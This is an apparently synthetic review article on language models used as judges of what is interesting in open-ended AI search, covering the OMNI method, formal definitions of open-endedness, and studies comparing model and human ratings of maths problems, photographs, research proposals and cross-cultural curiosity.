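# Human and training-data bias in AI judgments of what is interesting

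## How language models are used to judge what is interesting, and what bias means here

Some AI systems search without a fixed goal. They keep generating new tasks, research ideas, programs or images, and must choose at each step which ones to develop further. Many recent systems make this choice by prompting a language model to judge whether a candidate is interesting. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to predict text, and its developers have usually trained it further on the answers that human raters prefer.

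Language models are attractive judges of what is interesting because nobody has found a satisfactory formula for interest, yet people recognise it fairly easily and have written about it at length. But a model's judgments depend on what people happened to write and what raters happened to like. If those judgments are narrow, reflect mostly one culture, or merely favour the familiar, a search that relies on them will inherit the fault and build on it. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that designers usually leave the judgment to a language model or a hand-picked measure, and that nobody knows whether either matches what people value.

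### A generator, a judge and an archive

An open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed final goal. Its usual inspirations are biological evolution and human science and technology. In its current form, a generator proposes candidates, an interestingness judge selects which ones to pursue or keep, and an archive accumulates the results, from which the search picks its next starting points.

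*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for training simulated robots that has all these parts. Its archive starts with a few task descriptions in ordinary English. At each turn, the system picks a task from the archive at random and gathers the tasks most similar to it, both solved and failed. A language model uses these to write a new task. Another call to a model turns the description into code for a simulated world, including the rule that rewards success. A separate judge then compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive. If the judge finds it uninteresting, the system discards it before any training. Otherwise an agent practises the task by trial, error and reward, and the task enters the archive as a success or, after a limited number of revisions, as a failure.

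Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for checking whether a task is interesting after a model has already proposed it as interesting. The generator is given only part of the archive, and evaluating a solution is often easier for a model than producing a good one. Faldor and colleagues compare this process to a researcher getting an idea from a handful of papers and then having to check the wider literature.

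Automated research now uses the same pattern. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model grows an archive of research directions in machine learning. For each direction, the model writes a title, an experimental plan and a reason why the idea would be interesting to pursue. The system scores the ideas, discards those too close to published work, and runs experiments on the rest. One of the resulting papers passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop.

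The judge's decisions matter so much because they determine what enters the archive, which later results build on. A result may have little value in itself but make valuable later results reachable. Researchers call such a result a stepping stone, and it often looks unimportant when it first appears. If the judge rejects a stepping stone, the results that would have come from it are lost too, and nobody notices because they are never produced.

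### Why learnability is not enough

Older measures of interest did not rely on human taste. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) review the main ones and their failures in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. In a small world, an agent that seeks what it has rarely encountered ends up visiting everything equally often and then stops learning. An agent that seeks what it cannot predict will keep watching television static, which stays unpredictable but teaches it nothing. Using learning progress as the measure addresses both problems, because the agent then prefers tasks on which it is currently improving and ignores static and anything it has already mastered.

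Filtering tasks by learning progress does not remove trivial ones. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that could endlessly learn to rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations. They recreated this problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They started with 15 worthwhile tasks, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe, and added 90 numerical repeats ("collect 7 wood") and 1,023 tasks on which the agent always failed. Learning progress screens out the impossible tasks because the agent never improves on them, but it can't screen out the repeats because the agent does improve on those.

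Adding a demand for novelty does not help much, since a seventh piece of wood is also new in a way. A system still needs some sense of what is worth pursuing. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of artificial ecologies of language-model agents, reports that two of its experimental conditions had higher rates of novelty but scored only 0.63 and 0.60 on a measure of the artifacts' complexity, against 0.73 for the best condition. The new artifacts were mostly noise, and little accumulated from them. The problem is acute in mathematics, where most of the concepts a program could define do not merit study. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) notes that earlier theory-building programs relied on hard-coded measures to avoid such concepts.

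### The OMNI method step by step

OMNI stands for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness". It keeps learning progress as a filter and adds a language model as a second one. OMNI is the standard example of human anchoring, which means tying a search to what people find interesting, either through a person or through a model of people.

The calculation begins with learning progress, the recent change in the agent's rate of success on a task. At regular intervals the system tests the agent on every task and corrects the success rate for luck: it subtracts the rate that random actions achieve and divides by one minus that rate. It then keeps two running averages, a recent one and a slower one that lags behind. Before comparing them it passes each average p through the function

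f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)),

which stretches differences at the low end of the scale. If the slow average stands at 10% and the recent one at 20%, the measured progress is about 0.19. If they stand at 80% and 90%, it is about 0.015. Early, shaky gains on hard tasks therefore count for far more than a last bit of polish. The system takes the absolute difference, so that a task the agent is forgetting also attracts practice, and converts the results into sampling weights, which fix how often each task comes up in training.

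The algorithm then sorts the tasks by success rate and puts the top one in an "interesting" set without consulting the language model. It asks the model which of the remaining tasks are boring, given that set, and moves those aside. It then adds the remaining task with the highest success rate to the interesting set and asks the model again, repeating this until every task has a label. In Crafter, for example, "collect wood" might enter the set first. The model might then label the versions with two to ten pieces of wood as boring, and "place table" would enter next. Each judgment therefore depends on what the agent can do and which tasks are already in the set.

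Zhang and colleagues describe the query as one about what humans would typically find interesting to learn next, but the prompts do not mention humans. For Crafter, the researchers give GPT-3 the role of a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible, list the tasks the player does well, and ask for a true or false for each of the others. For BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions, they use the later model GPT-4 and add a rough definition of interesting tasks as ones that differ sufficiently from what the agent can do and are "novel, diverse and at least worth learning". The human standard enters mainly through the model's training data. Some of it also enters through worked examples in the prompts, in which the researchers marked repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting, so the model's judgments partly reflect those researchers' taste.

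Finally, the system multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so they sum to one. It repeats the whole procedure at each evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues trust the model because it has trained on vast amounts of human writing. They argue that people write about what they find interesting or boring, so the model has already learned the concept. This shows that the model had the opportunity to learn what interests people, but not whose writing dominated its training or whether later tuning preserved what it learned. Writing is also a partial record of interest, since people seldom describe things they passed over without noticing. Agents using OMNI learned more tasks than agents using learning progress alone, but in Crafter the researchers had added the trivial tasks themselves.

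The model's verdicts can greatly change what the agent practises. Suppose ten tasks have equal learning progress, so each receives 10% of the practice. If the model correctly calls nine of them boring, their weights fall to 0.001 each, while the tenth keeps a weight of 1. The combined share of the nine drops from 90% to 0.009/1.009, or about 0.9%, and nearly all the practice goes to the tenth task, as it should. If the model instead wrongly calls just one task boring, and the agent needs that task for something later, its share falls from 10% to 0.001/9.001, or about 0.011%. The agent then practises it about once in nine thousand attempts instead of once in ten. The share of each of the other nine tasks rises only from 10% to 11.1%, so their figures look normal.

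The mistake may not be permanent, because the system keeps testing the agent on suppressed tasks, and skill may carry over from related ones. But asking the same model again is a weak remedy for a systematic error. It was even weaker in these experiments because Zhang and colleagues stored the model's replies and reused them across runs to save money, so even a chance mistake would recur whenever the same question was asked.

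They also found a real case of this error. When they added tasks with synonymous names, the model labeled "gather wood" boring for an agent that could already "collect wood". That would be a good judgment for a human who knows English, but the agent had no knowledge of language and had to learn the second name from scratch. Once they explained this in the prompt, the model reversed its answer.

### Interestingness as an observer's choice

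OMNI deliberately leaves "interesting" undefined. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) is more formal and defines open-endedness relative to an observer, a person or model that judges whether a search's output is new and can be learned from. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, numbered by time. After seeing the artifacts up to time t, the observer predicts a later artifact T, and a loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, in which E stands for the average over chance.

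- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. In words, if the observer stopped learning at any moment, there would always be something further ahead that is harder to predict than what came before it.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. In words, seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

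The television example shows why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. An observer watching static soon learns its statistics, and frames further ahead are then no harder to predict than nearer ones, so the static is not novel. If someone keeps switching to unrelated random channels, the observer keeps being surprised, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs novel but learns nothing from them, a student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and can learn from them, and a superintelligent alien understands them at once and sees nothing new.

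Hughes and colleagues account for interest through the observer's choice of loss, and neither condition contains the word "interesting". The interesting parts of an artifact are the features that the observer has decided are useful to learn about. A research student reading a paper attends to the method and ignores the font, so a loss that matches the student's interests would not penalize a wrong guess about the font. Similarly, if a system that composes melodies repeats one sequence of pitches in ever more inventive rhythms, an observer whose loss scores only pitch will find no novelty in the system's output, but a drummer whose loss scores rhythm might find the system open-ended. The definition allows either loss without ranking them, as long as the observer fixes the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system.

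This introduces taste, and with it the possibility of bias. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers, partly for safety, and suggest that a "proxy observer" inside the system could steer it towards what the outside observer will find novel and learnable. They cite OMNI as early evidence for this. An interestingness judge is a proxy observer in this sense, and its bias is the difference between its standards and those of the observer it stands in for. This difference is hard to measure because a model that answers true or false has no explicit loss that researchers can inspect, so they have to infer its standards from its choices.

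A search can also satisfy both conditions, novelty and learnability, and still miss a great deal. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this with an example from the board game Go. Programs modelled on AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, yet they had weaknesses so simple that amateurs could learn to exploit them. A judge that steers a search away from a whole region may therefore break neither condition.

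Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise the more basic objection that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring anything that improves its performance. They instead measure useful information, the minimum an agent must know about its environment to reach a given level of reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising this quantity in proportion to time. A choice among a fixed, finite set of actions is not open-ended, because finding the best one takes only limited information. This definition doesn't depend on an observer's taste, but somebody still has to decide what earns reward.

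### Three meanings of bias

People who call a model's taste biased may be making any of three complaints, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most familiar kind of bias is a skewed average taste, in which the judge's typical verdict differs from that of some reference group. Whether a judge counts as biased in this sense depends on the group chosen. Researchers can compare the model's ratings with those of the general public, with the selections of experts, or with the ratings of people from several cultures, and a judge may match one group but not another. Gangloff observes that pure mathematicians prize a result that gains a place in the conceptual framework of their subject, while scientists value mathematics for what it lets them model, compute or predict. A judge that suited the first group perfectly would look skewed to the second. Agreement within a group also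 does not make its taste correct. Gangloff treats agreement among evaluators from one culture as evidence only of intersubjectivity, since they may have learned to value the same things together.

Judgments of interest can also be checked against later usefulness, which doesn't depend on opinion. A judge is then biased if it undervalues candidates that prove useful. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that what advances a human learner need not advance an artificial one, whose architecture and existing knowledge are quite different. They define interest as a forecast of future progress in compression, meaning how much shorter the learner's description of all its data will become. By this standard, the human raters may be the ones who are biased. The standard is hard to apply because checking a single forecast may take a full round of training.

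A model's failure to reflect the range of people's tastes is harder to detect than a skew in its average taste. Suppose 60 of 100 readers prefer story A and 40 prefer story B. A model that always picks A agrees with the majority and would pass a test of average taste, but a search that uses it to choose stories would never keep B. The model's judgments should therefore be compared with the full distribution of verdicts in a group, among the public, among experts or across cultures. A judge midway between two cultures matches their combined average but may represent neither. If the standard is later usefulness, the test is whether valuable results grew out of candidates that only a minority would have kept. One suspected cause of this narrowing is preference tuning, the further training that makes a model favour the answers raters prefer.

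The remaining complaint is that all models share the same taste. Testing it requires comparing how much models agree with one another with how much people do, whether members of the public, experts or raters from different cultures. If models agree much more than people do, consulting a second model adds little. The early evidence is mixed. Gangloff had two models from different developers rate the significance of theorems and found that they agreed closely. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models each choose 20 constraints for a story from a larger pool, 30 times over. Each model's choices overlapped from run to run more than chance would produce, and the models kept distinct profiles. The reason may be that mathematics has an established body of opinion that every model can pick up from its training text, whereas the story task has no such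 consensus. Close agreement may also mean only that both judges are right, so later usefulness matters here too. A shared taste does most damage when the models all overlook the same productive candidates.

### A biased judge and a narrow generator

An archive can fill with near-duplicates because the generator proposed nothing else, so they don't prove that the judge is bad at recognizing what is interesting. *DEI* (2026), a study of evolutionary search, states that every language model has its own distribution over the programs it writes, shaped by its training data, architecture and tuning. Running many copies of one model in parallel therefore gives more samples from the same distribution. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers where many would be acceptable.

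Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, separate the two faults with a simple model. Let M be the average quality of the candidates, O the expected quality of the best one, and s the skill of the selector, from 0 for a random pick to 1 for a perfect one. The expected quality of the chosen candidate is then

Q = s·O + (1 − s)·M.

If the candidates are all alike, O equals M, so s has no effect and even a perfect judge gains nothing. If they vary, the result depends on the judge's skill. For example, if the best single model produces work of quality 7, and a mixed team's candidates average 6 with the best at 9, the team beats the single model only if s exceeds (7 − 6)/(9 − 6), or one third. This calculation assumes one agreed scale of quality. People who disagree about what is interesting don't share such a scale, so the same judge could have a high s on one group's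 scale and a low s on another's.

The faults are hard to tell apart even in careful experiments. When Maryanskyy and colleagues had independent judges compare answers from copies of a single model, all 756 verdicts were ties. They took this as a sign that the answers were practically identical, but acknowledged that the judges might instead have missed small differences.

The cleanest remedy is to give the same candidates to different judges, or to give one judge candidates from different generators. OMNI allows this only in some of its forms. In Crafter and BabyAI, the researchers supplied the full list of tasks, so the language model only judged them, and any narrowness it introduced came from its verdicts. In a third environment, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and judged them interesting in the same reply. A kitchen task that never appeared might be one GPT-4 would have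 rejected or one it would never have thought of, and it is impossible to tell which from the search records. Training a generator to produce what the judge rates highly would make the two even harder to separate. Zhang and colleagues expect that under such training the judge might eventually stop being a good indicator of what is interesting, and they propose to keep correcting it with new human ratings.

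## Experiments comparing model and human ratings of interest

The most direct way to test a model's judgments of interest is to have the model and a group of people rate the same items. The researchers choose the items in advance, so a generator that produces only a narrow range of items can't distort the result the way it can in a live search.

A test of this kind measures agreement on the chosen items, but not how a judge affects a long search, where each verdict changes what the judge sees next. That effect depends on which items the judge gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a valuable result can be reached only through a chain of ten intermediate results, and the judge must recognize each one as interesting. If the judge is right about 90% of items and its mistakes are random, the chance that it accepts all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If a second judge is also right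 about 90% of items but its mistakes all fall on one kind of item, it blocks every chain that contains that kind and accepts all the others. Both judges would score 90% in a rating experiment.

### Ratings of mathematics problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared how interesting people and language models find mathematics problems. They recruited 63 people with some college mathematics on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. They took eight problems from American school contests and wrote a variant of each, for example by enlarging the numbers, adding a step or making the wording ambiguous. Two control problems brought the total to 18. Each participant saw both controls and one version of each contest problem, thought about every problem for at least a minute, and rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who rated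 "What is 28 + 13?" above 90 for interest.

Twelve models from five families rated the same problems, 20 times each. In a separate survey, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated past Olympiad problems and said what makes a problem interesting to them.

Mishra and colleagues first averaged people's ratings and each model's ratings for each problem, then computed the squared correlation (R²) between the two sets of means. R² runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in people's means that a straight-line prediction from the model's means explains. It ignores differences in overall level, so a model that scored every problem exactly 20 points higher than people did would still get an R² of 1. For interest, the models' R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, and the Mistral family came closest to people. For difficulty, the order reversed, with most of the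 Mistral models doing badly and other families doing better.

These figures are best judged against a noise ceiling, which estimates how much of the variation in people's average ratings is predictable. The averages contain noise that no model can predict, because other participants would have produced somewhat different ones. To calculate the ceiling, Mishra and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and correlated one half's averages with the other's. The R² between halves was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.87).

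A score of 0.78 does not show that a model predicts what people like better than people do, because the human R² of 0.72 compares two halves of the raters, whose averages are noisier than the full-sample average used to score the models. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by estimating the reliability of the full average as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. Here r is the square root of 0.72, about 0.85, which gives a reliability of roughly 0.92. A perfect predictor of average taste could therefore reach an R² of about 0.92, though the wide interval makes that figure uncertain too. The problem set is also small, and an obviously dull item such as 28 + 13 raises the correlation of any judge that can spot it. Even so, the best models track this group's average taste well.

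The ceiling on agreement can be much lower for other kinds of judgment. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects measures of agreement among human raters, on scales where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among manuscript reviewers averages 0.17 across 48 studies. It reaches 0.16 for crowd ratings of how funny tweets are and 0.39 for experts' verdicts on the structure of short stories. A model may therefore predict people's sense of humour badly only because people disagree with each other.

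### A matching average with the wrong spread

An average does not show whether a judge reflects the variety of people's tastes. Mishra and colleagues compared whole sets of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of points the ratings in one set must move to match the other. For two lists of equal length, this is the average gap between ratings in the same position after both lists are sorted.

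Suppose five people rate a problem 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a model asked five times answers 60 every time. Both averages are 60, but the distance is (40 + 20 + 0 + 20 + 40)/5, or 24. A second model that answers 15, 35, 55, 75 and 95 has an average of 55, which is slightly too low, but a distance of only 5.

Two random halves of the human sample were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 points from people and was the only one of the twelve models whose confidence interval overlapped with the human one. GPT-5 was 21.2 points away and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9, close to the first model in the example. Part of these distances can come from rating everything too high or too low, because the measure reflects a shift in the overall level of ratings as well as a narrow spread.

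Mistral 7B's ratings are close to people's partly because of randomness in its answers. These figures come from models run at a temperature of 1.0, where temperature controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of 0.3, Mistral 7B's distance rises to 19.0. People who give a problem 20 points may consistently dislike problems of that kind, but a model that answers randomly can match the spread of human ratings on every problem without having any consistent preferences. A distance computed one problem at a time would not reflect this difference.

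Pooling ratings from different models restored the spread seen in human ratings. Mishra and colleagues tried all 4,083 combinations of two or more of the twelve models and drew ratings at random from each pool. Ratings from the best pool, three Mistral models and o3, were 9.07 points from the human ratings, about the same distance as between two halves of the human sample. Because one of so many combinations might fit by luck, the researchers also chose pools using four-fifths of the problems and tested them on the remaining fifth, where the distance was 9.13.

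Adding models to a pool did not always bring its ratings closer to people's. The combined ratings of GPT-5 and o3 were still 20.6 points away from human ratings, and enlarging the best pool tended to make it worse, probably because models from the same family give similar ratings. The researchers also needed human ratings to choose a pool, so a designer without them could easily pick a bad one.

The benefit also depends on how a search combines the judges' ratings. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a study of methods for describing how two language models behave differently, has GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 rate how interesting each proposed difference is, then averages the three scores to reduce the influence of any one model's bias. Averaging does reduce it, but also discards the disagreement that made Mishra and colleagues' pool resemble people. If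 two judges give a candidate 30 points and a third gives it 90, the average is 50, and a cut-off at 60 always rejects the candidate. If the search instead used the rating of one judge picked at random each time, it would keep the candidate a third of the time.

### Interest confused with difficulty

People did not treat an interesting problem and a difficult one as the same thing. When Mishra and colleagues compared each participant's two sets of ratings, the R² between them averaged 0.47, with large differences from person to person. For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, they report values of 0.9 or more, although their detailed results put GPT-5 at 0.86. Their figures for people and for five of the models, at a temperature of 1.0, are:

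| Rater | Distance from people's ratings of interest | R² between own ratings of interest and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.5 (between halves) | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.1 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 0.96 |

Llama 4 Scout separates interest from difficulty fairly well, yet its ratings of interest are far from people's, so a model can have one fault without the other. Some of the gap between 0.47 and 0.9 may also be noise, because one person's single ratings are less steady than a model's repeated ones. But if a model used as a judge in a search really does equate interest with difficulty, it will keep steering the search toward harder problems and pass over easy ones that contain an elegant idea.

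Olympiad competitors most often called a problem interesting because its statement was simple and elegant, its solution was elegant, or the solution needed no sophisticated techniques. They also rated how much each of 11 possible reasons matters to them in general, on a four-point scale, and their answers covered the whole scale for every reason. Mishra and colleagues put the same questions to each model 50 times. Most models used only one or two points of the scale for any given reason, and only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B came near the human pattern. Like their scores, the models' reasons varied less than people's.

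The length of the models' reasoning is consistent with the idea that they confuse interest with difficulty. On the school contest problems, four reasoning models reasoned longer about problems they then rated as interesting, and also about those they rated as difficult. On Olympiad problems, the link between length and interest disappeared. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the models spend most of their reasoning on understanding these problems.

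### Choices between photographs

In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 1,000 everyday photographs from Flickr. For each photograph, five crowd workers said whether it interested them, and GPT-4o answered a similar question five times. The model matched the human majority on 92.9% of the photographs, but this agreement means almost nothing because nearly every photograph got a yes. Of the photographs on which at least four of the five workers agreed, the workers called 99.9% interesting. A program that always answered yes would therefore have beaten GPT-4o, which matched people on 93.6% of that group. A judge that answers such a question about each candidate alone would filter out very little.

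Abdullahu and Grabner then made 2,500 random pairs and asked which photograph in each pair was more interesting. People now disagreed much more. At least four of five workers chose the same photograph in 56.3% of the pairs, compared with 37.5% expected by chance. When GPT-4o was shown each pair in both orders, it chose the second photograph both times in 36% of the pairs.

The study dropped the 901 pairs on which GPT-4o's choice changed with the order of the two items. On the remaining 1,599, GPT-4o agreed with the human majority 66.2% of the time. Agreement was 73.8% where people largely agreed with one another and 56.5% where they did not. On each dropped pair, GPT-4o's choice matched the majority in only one of the two orders, or half the time on average. A search that asked GPT-4o once about each of the 2,500 pairs would therefore have matched the majority on only about 60% of them.

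On pairs of photographs where people largely agreed, GPT-4o predicted their choices better than every older method, though some crude methods came close. Picking the photograph with more Flickr comments matched people's choices on 68.0% of these pairs. GPT-4o's choices matched the comment counts (74.8%) and a program that scores beauty (75.1%) slightly more often than they matched people's choices. Abdullahu and Grabner suspect that training data explains the link between GPT-4o's choices and popularity. GPT-4o may have learned what attracts attention online as much as what interests a particular viewer.

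The disagreements clustered by subject. People and GPT-4o both tended to choose photographs of birds, flowers and landscapes, and to pass over those of people in ordinary situations. They agreed on fewer than half of the comparisons involving musicians on stage. GPT-4o also gave action and vivid colour as reasons for choosing photographs that the workers never preferred. In one pair, all five workers chose a bird, while GPT-4o chose an insect all five times and praised its craftsmanship. The insect was a metal sculpture, which the workers may not have noticed at a glance. The workers earned one cent per answer and often explained their choices with a single word such as "nice", so not every disagreement is evidence of poor judgment by the model.

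Abdullahu and Grabner told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, in one of two age groups. When the images matched obvious stereotypes, the model's answers changed with the persona, and it preferred a car as a man and a pink flower as a woman. On everyday photographs, all eight personas gave identical answers for all 116 pairs that passed the check for order effects. That check may have removed the pairs that were hardest to choose between, where the personas would have been most likely to differ.

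GPT-4o's choices were still somewhat useful as training data. Abdullahu and Grabner trained a small program to rank photographs. It predicted new human choices 77.5% of the time when trained on human choices and 73.4% of the time when trained on GPT-4o's.

### Preferences among research proposals

A research proposal can be good without being interesting. Interest depends on whether the answer would be worth having, while quality also depends on whether the method could deliver it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* separates the two by telling its judges to assume that a hypothesis is true and rate only how much attention it would then deserve. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead test whether models can recognise a workable method. Their benchmark, *SoundnessBench*, contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, along with the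 reviewers' soundness scores. A model could be good at rating interest but bad at recognising a workable method, or the reverse.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measure a mixture of the two by testing whether models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 93 proposals that people had written for a fellowship at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and asked it what questions might have motivated them. After discarding poor questions and adding some of their own, they had 45, from which the model wrote 135 new proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored these from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Each proposal was scored by four researchers, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

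Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher from the other pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and near chance for those held with weaker confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only strong-confidence preferences from after the discussion where the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers match the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, that researcher's preference matched the label 83% of the time.

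Leading models scored between about 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, but only with the largest reasoning allowance; with a small one it scored 48%. The margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so the models' ranking is unreliable, but the gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is larger than that margin. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both ranked among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

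Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall 60%, this implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A score below chance on so few pairs can be bad luck, but it can also come from consistently following a misleading cue. The instructions told both researchers and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question. Judging by the models' written justifications, this still drove 42% of their predictions on same-question pairs and 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A judge in a search usually receives similar context, such as a list of what the agent can already do, and might also give it too much weight.

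Other weaknesses resembled GPT-4o's. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The justifications suggest this was because the models often used the examples to check which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning what made a proposal good.

Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison favours people. The researchers could discuss the proposals and revise their scores, while each model worked alone, and before discussion the researchers hardly agreed with one another either. One developer replied that a good reasoning model should make better use of extra thinking than of a staged discussion, but accepted that "models perform worse than pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage" might be a fairer conclusion. Another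 reader doubted that either side had enough time. Each researcher had about six minutes per proposal alone and four in discussion, and the models could not search the web.

There is also no record of which proposals would have led to good research. The ten researchers came from a single fellowship programme and one research centre, and may share assumptions they learned there. A model whose ratings differ from theirs could still be right about how useful a proposal would turn out to be. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, tried to avoid this problem by asking models to predict how quickly papers gather citations. Models did badly at that as well, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of research taste.

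Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and progress on it can be scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as including the ability to pick interesting problems, but tests only how well a model designs and interprets experiments on a given problem. Across eight machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model's skill at solving a given problem is therefore poor evidence that it shares experts' views on which problems are worth working on.

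### Creative work and candidates written by models

Model ratings can agree well with human ratings overall but miss the difference a study is looking for. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams writing creative proposals with an AI assistant, ten models and a panel of people scored every proposal by the same rubric. The two panels' scores for the teams correlated at 0.61, and both panels rated teams with AI access above teams without it. But the human scores also differed by 0.59 standard deviations between teams that had the assistant early and teams that had it late. In the models' scores, this difference was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

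Part of the reason is that the human panel penalized breadth more than the model panel did. Human scores fell by 0.179 points for each additional proposal in a submission, while model scores fell by 0.063. A selector that scored like the models would therefore penalize teams less for submitting many ideas without choosing among them.

How well models and people agree about a text can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote it. *CLIN* (2026) compares model and human ratings of short Persian literary texts. The model closest to people varied by quality; for example, DeepSeek-V3 was closest on originality and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on fluency. No model agreed well with people about how attractive or moving a text was. Agreement about emotion and overall creativity fell considerably further on texts that models had written.

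Mishra and colleagues found a similar drop in mathematics. They asked three models for contest problems that would interest people, removed the invalid ones by hand, and had 30 new participants rate a selection without knowing where the problems came from. The participants found many of them interesting. The average ratings were 59.4 for Mistral 7B, 62.5 for o3 and 62.8 for Qwen 235B Thinking. These averages did not differ significantly, so the model that best matched the spread of human ratings was not a better source of interesting problems. Qwen wrote both the highest-rated problem, which was about four-digit numbers whose alternate digits have equal sums and scored 82.6, and the lowest-rated, which scored 43.5.

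The models agreed with people much less on the model-written problems than on the human-written ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed most closely, but its correlation with people's ratings was 0.336 (an R² of about 0.11) and not statistically significant. Even the worst model had reached about 0.48 on the human-written problems. A model's agreement with people on the human-written problems did not predict its agreement on the model-written ones.

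One possible cause is that the model-written problems differ from the human-written contest problems. When Mishra and colleagues mapped 360 model-written problems by similarity of meaning, most fell into different regions from the contest problems. This matters for open-ended search because in a system such as OMNI-EPIC, a model writes every task after the first few. A judge that did well on human-written items may be far less reliable on model-written ones. However, the evidence comes from a small set of problems, and if people disagreed more about them than about the contest problems, some of the drop would reflect a lower noise ceiling.

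## Evidence on whose culture and taste the models reflect

The raters in these experiments came from a few narrow groups, such as online crowd workers, Olympiad competitors and AI safety researchers. A model's judgments could match those of all these groups and still differ greatly from those of most people in Brazil or Vietnam. Few studies ask people in many countries to rate the same items as a model, so the evidence on whose taste a model reflects is mostly indirect. It comes from the questions people post online, the musicians and films that models favour, and the make-up of their training text.

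### What people ask about in 18 countries

Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, compared the questions people ask with the questions models write when they take on a national identity. The 4,455 human questions came from Yahoo! Answers, a question-and-answer website that closed in 2021, and covered 18 countries and 16 topics. The researchers machine-translated the non-English questions into English. They then told six models to assume they came from each country in turn and to write ten questions on each topic based on that country's culture. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to rank the 16 topics by how interesting people in that country find them. They call this framework CUEST.

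The questions were scored for style on ambiguous words, rhetorical devices, open-endedness and cohesion (how closely neighbouring sentences connect). People's questions were more ambiguous and more cohesive, while the models' were more open-ended. People's scores also varied much more between countries than the models' scores did when the country in the prompt changed, with standard deviations of 0.0785 and 0.029.

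The models came closest to people in Western countries, which here include Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia, and were furthest from people in East Asia. They were also closest to people in the West in a second comparison, which counted words linked to traits such as individualism. Borah and colleagues conclude that models flatten cultural differences and align more with how Western people express curiosity.

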